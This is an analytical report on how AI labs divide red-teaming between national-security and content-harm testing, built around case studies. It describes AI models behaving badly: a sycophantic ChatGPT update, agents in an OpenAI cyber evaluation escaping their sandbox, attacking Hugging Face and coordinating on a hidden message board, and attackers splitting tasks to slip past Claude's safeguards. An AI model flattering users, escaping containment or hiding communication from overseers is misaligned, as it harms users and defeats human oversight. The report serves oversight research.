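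The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and trains the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

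Neither track had a launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI's model spec discouraged it, but the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The national-security track had no reason to test for it, because OpenAI's preparedness framework covers a minor update only if the model's capabilities rise unexpectedly, and excessive flattery isn't a new capability. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had written in that framework that it was still studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including effects on emotional well-being. But it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, part of the launch process.

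Before the launch, some of the expert testers who talk to each new model at OpenAI thought this one felt slightly off, though the case otherwise looks like the gap that critics of the split predict. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. It relied on the users' reaction and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A joint red team with the same tests and managers would probably have lost that argument too. Safety staff were mostly testing against attackers, while product staff were measuring whether users liked the replies. Nobody had a formal test for whether the replies were bad for the users who liked them. This gap was between safety testing and product testing, so merging the weapons testers with the hate-speech testers would not have closed it.

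OpenAI had a way to catch such problems after release. In February, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that monitored how people used its models and how the models behaved, then passed the lessons to the teams working on safety earlier in the process. In April, the company spent two days watching early usage and reading feedback before it acted. Its response limited how long the fault lasted, but users had already encountered it.

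After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also admitted that it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In a review of its safeguards later in 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave unsuitable replies in mental-health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o. It conceded that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and named long conversations as an area to improve.

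In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard baseline tests. OpenAI says language models grade the replies against its policies. It reported that acceptable replies rose between the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 51 to 98 per cent on emotional reliance and from 27 to 93 per cent on mental health.

The August model had done much better on subjects that OpenAI already tested, scoring 65 per cent on threatening harassment and 93 per cent on extremism. This is roughly what we'd expect if a lab fixes only what it measures. But the comparison is rough, because difficulty may vary a lot between subjects. The October update also targeted mental health and emotional reliance, so large gains on those two tests were likely.

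OpenAI was still testing for emotional reliance a year later, with GPT-6 Astra. It therefore closed this gap by adding tests to the content track, about six months after the failure, without having to merge any teams.

### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google

Persuasion is a more direct test of the gap hypothesis because OpenAI included it as one of four subjects in its first preparedness framework, then removed it in April 2025.

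OpenAI's main reason was that it defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on recording where AI-generated content came from.

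thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", the label OpenAI gives to subjects that might later qualify for tracking. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its ordinary rules on model behaviour and usage. The second would amount to a transfer from the national-security track to the content track.

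Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a capability threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework for severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a great deal.

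The two companies disagree less about the danger than their lists suggest. The lists differ mainly because each company uses a different rule to decide what to include. Google also expects this kind of harm to develop relatively slowly, and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It uses these points to argue against very costly security for such a model, but keeps the harm on its list. OpenAI's criteria exclude a harm that is slow and can be remedied, even if it is large.

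Being on the list appears to have led to tests at Google. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate participants on topics such as simulated investments and dietary supplements, then measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether the tactics worked. The models were least successful on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another.

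That last result matters for how labs divide the work, because a general manipulation score could hide a serious weakness in one field. King notes that the research did not cover manipulation on subjects that break Google's policies, such as terrorism and child safety, which the company tests separately, so someone has to check for gaps between the two sets of tests.

The best evidence on AI systems' ability to persuade comes from outside the companies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table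 gives the changes in agreement in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with control | Extra shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the subjects, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Most of them made a second attempt after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind.

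The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

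In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so persuasion between friends or face to face could work differently.

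These experiments and Google's are a good answer to OpenAI if it dropped persuasion because it thought nobody could measure it, but not if it thought the harm wasn't severe enough. A shift of two points several months after one conversation is far less severe than thousands of deaths, though nobody has tested the effect of many such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their systems to persuade mainly with information, which Google would not count as manipulation if the information was true.

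OpenAI's decision is therefore defensible under its own rules. It is unclear whether the content track took over the testing as well as the policy. Outsiders did some of the testing, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released after the change. No known disaster followed from dropping the subject, so the case shows unclear responsibility but not yet harm.

### Grok's sexualised images

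Sexual images of real people were already a standard subject of content testing when Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began producing them on a large scale in early 2026. Users had it sexualise photographs of people who had not consented. The images appeared on X, where the people in them and other users could see them.

This case is hard to call a gap between the tracks. OpenAI's outside testers had looked at sexual content before the release of DALL-E 3 in 2023, and publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, was already a crime in the United States. Seeing the danger of letting people alter photographs of strangers required no expertise in weapons or hacking. xAI also owned X, so one company could change the model, restrict the feature and remove the images.

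A weak content-harm track explains the failure better. xAI's staff may not have tested the feature enough, or they may have warned about it and been overruled, as some of OpenAI's testers were over sycophancy. The first problem would call for more testing and the second for giving testers more authority. Only internal records could show which one occurred.

The images also don't show that national-security work displaced content work at xAI, because a company that spent little on either kind of testing could have had the same failure.

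### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the reverse of the Grok case because it was a failure in the specialists' own field. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment. They attacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. For months beforehand, the AI agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

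The specialists had not overlooked this harm. Hacking and autonomous action were both on the national-security list, and OpenAI's 2025 framework described something close to this danger. It warned that a model with strong hacking skills, able to work alone for long periods, might get past sandboxes and monitoring and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before models with High cyber capability were used at large scale inside the company.

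Both containment and monitoring failed. OpenAI said afterwards that it had always watched its agents closely in what it considered its highest-risk work, but not in other work. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, which was running the test, found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR concluded in a short independent investigation published in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

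More content testers would have helped little, because the breakout involved no abusive user or forbidden reply. A division within the specialist track might have mattered. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity but treated long-range autonomy as only a research category, and a hacking test poses a new danger when the model can act for months without direction. But it is a guess that this distinction affected how staff set up the evaluation. OpenAI's disputed reorganisation of its preparedness work cannot have caused the breakout because, as TNW points out, it came weeks later.

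In August OpenAI announced new monitoring rules, which it said were not a direct reaction to this incident. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Because all three teams receive the same alert, none can assume that another has dealt with it. Forlini reports that the new controls add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training.

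### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

People who monitor a product for misuse can also find national-security harms. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

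Anthropic credits the investigation to Threat Intelligence, a team within its Safeguards organisation that looks into real cases of misuse. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic had been testing for cyberattacks, which were on the national-security list. It wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had also been tracking how attackers used AI. The specialists had measured the growing capability, and staff who monitored the product found someone using it. The division of labour worked as it should, which is evidence against the idea that a harm belonging to one track will be missed when it appears in the other.

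But the group had already broken into organisations by the time it was detected. The attackers claimed to be doing defensive security work and split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate alone. A tester who judged one reply at a time might have passed them all. Only the sustained pattern of activity revealed the operation. A joint team that also judged single replies would have had the same limitation.

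Anthropic is also the only source for who noticed the operation. The company could see only what happened on its own service, and it did not report how many similar operations it had failed to detect. One success proves that the handover can work at Anthropic, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

### A nuclear filter built with government experts

The strongest case for specialists comes from red-teaming for nuclear weapons risks, where nothing went wrong. Secrecy makes nuclear weapons difficult for an AI lab to study, and OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

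In April 2024, Anthropic began a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that people without access to classified information could use it.

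Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier for conversations with Claude. To test it, they generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores were correct. Anthropic then made changes, and they repeated the process. This way the government did not have to reveal classified information and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations.

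In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal roughly what was in the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

$$0.962 = 0.948h + (1-h)$$

so *h* is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves fewer harmless ones to test for false alarms. If there were 300 prompts altogether, for example, only about 80 would have been harmless. By the rule of thumb for a clean test, the true false-alarm rate could then be as high as about 4 per cent.

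Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, where conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab scans a million conversations, 20 of which are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. The classifier would catch about 19 of the dangerous ones and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms, so staff would need a second way to sort the flagged conversations.

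The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on a share of its real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons and the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests and did not know it was in use. This was a useful blind check, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic, and people trying to hide their purpose may be harder to catch than testers writing deliberately alarming prompts.

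This is the clearest example of specialist knowledge reaching the product. Anthropic's product staff could not have written the list themselves, and the NNSA could help them without joining the product team. The case for separate specialists is stronger here than in most of the other evidence, because secrecy required some separation. But the result also depended on a deliberate handover, with a list both sides could use and several rounds of checking. Anthropic published the details through its Frontier Red Team, which studies what advanced models mean for national security, and planned to share the approach with other labs.

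### A biased sample

Six well-known cases cannot show how often a split causes harm, since they drew attention because something dramatic happened, the public could see the results, or a company chose to write about them. Anthropic had good reason to write about an espionage campaign it had stopped and a filter that worked, but a lab has much less reason to disclose that its two teams each ignored the same warning.

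News coverage could easily exaggerate how many failures fall between the two tracks. Suppose a lab has 200 failures in a year, 180 on subjects that one of its tracks already tests and 20 on subjects between the tracks. If reporters write about 5 per cent of the first group, because those failures are familiar, and 80 per cent of the second, because those are strange, the public will hear of 9 from the first group and 16 from the second. Nearly two-thirds of the publicised failures would then come from between the tracks, compared with a tenth of all failures.

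Known cases can also underrepresent harms that neither track looks for, because the lab may have no test for them, no complaint category and no one who would recognise them. A woman whose former partner uses an assistant to track her may never learn that it helped him. Sycophancy became public quickly because the product had a huge number of users, many of whom could see that the flattery was absurd. Less visible harms that fall between the tracks could continue for years without being documented.
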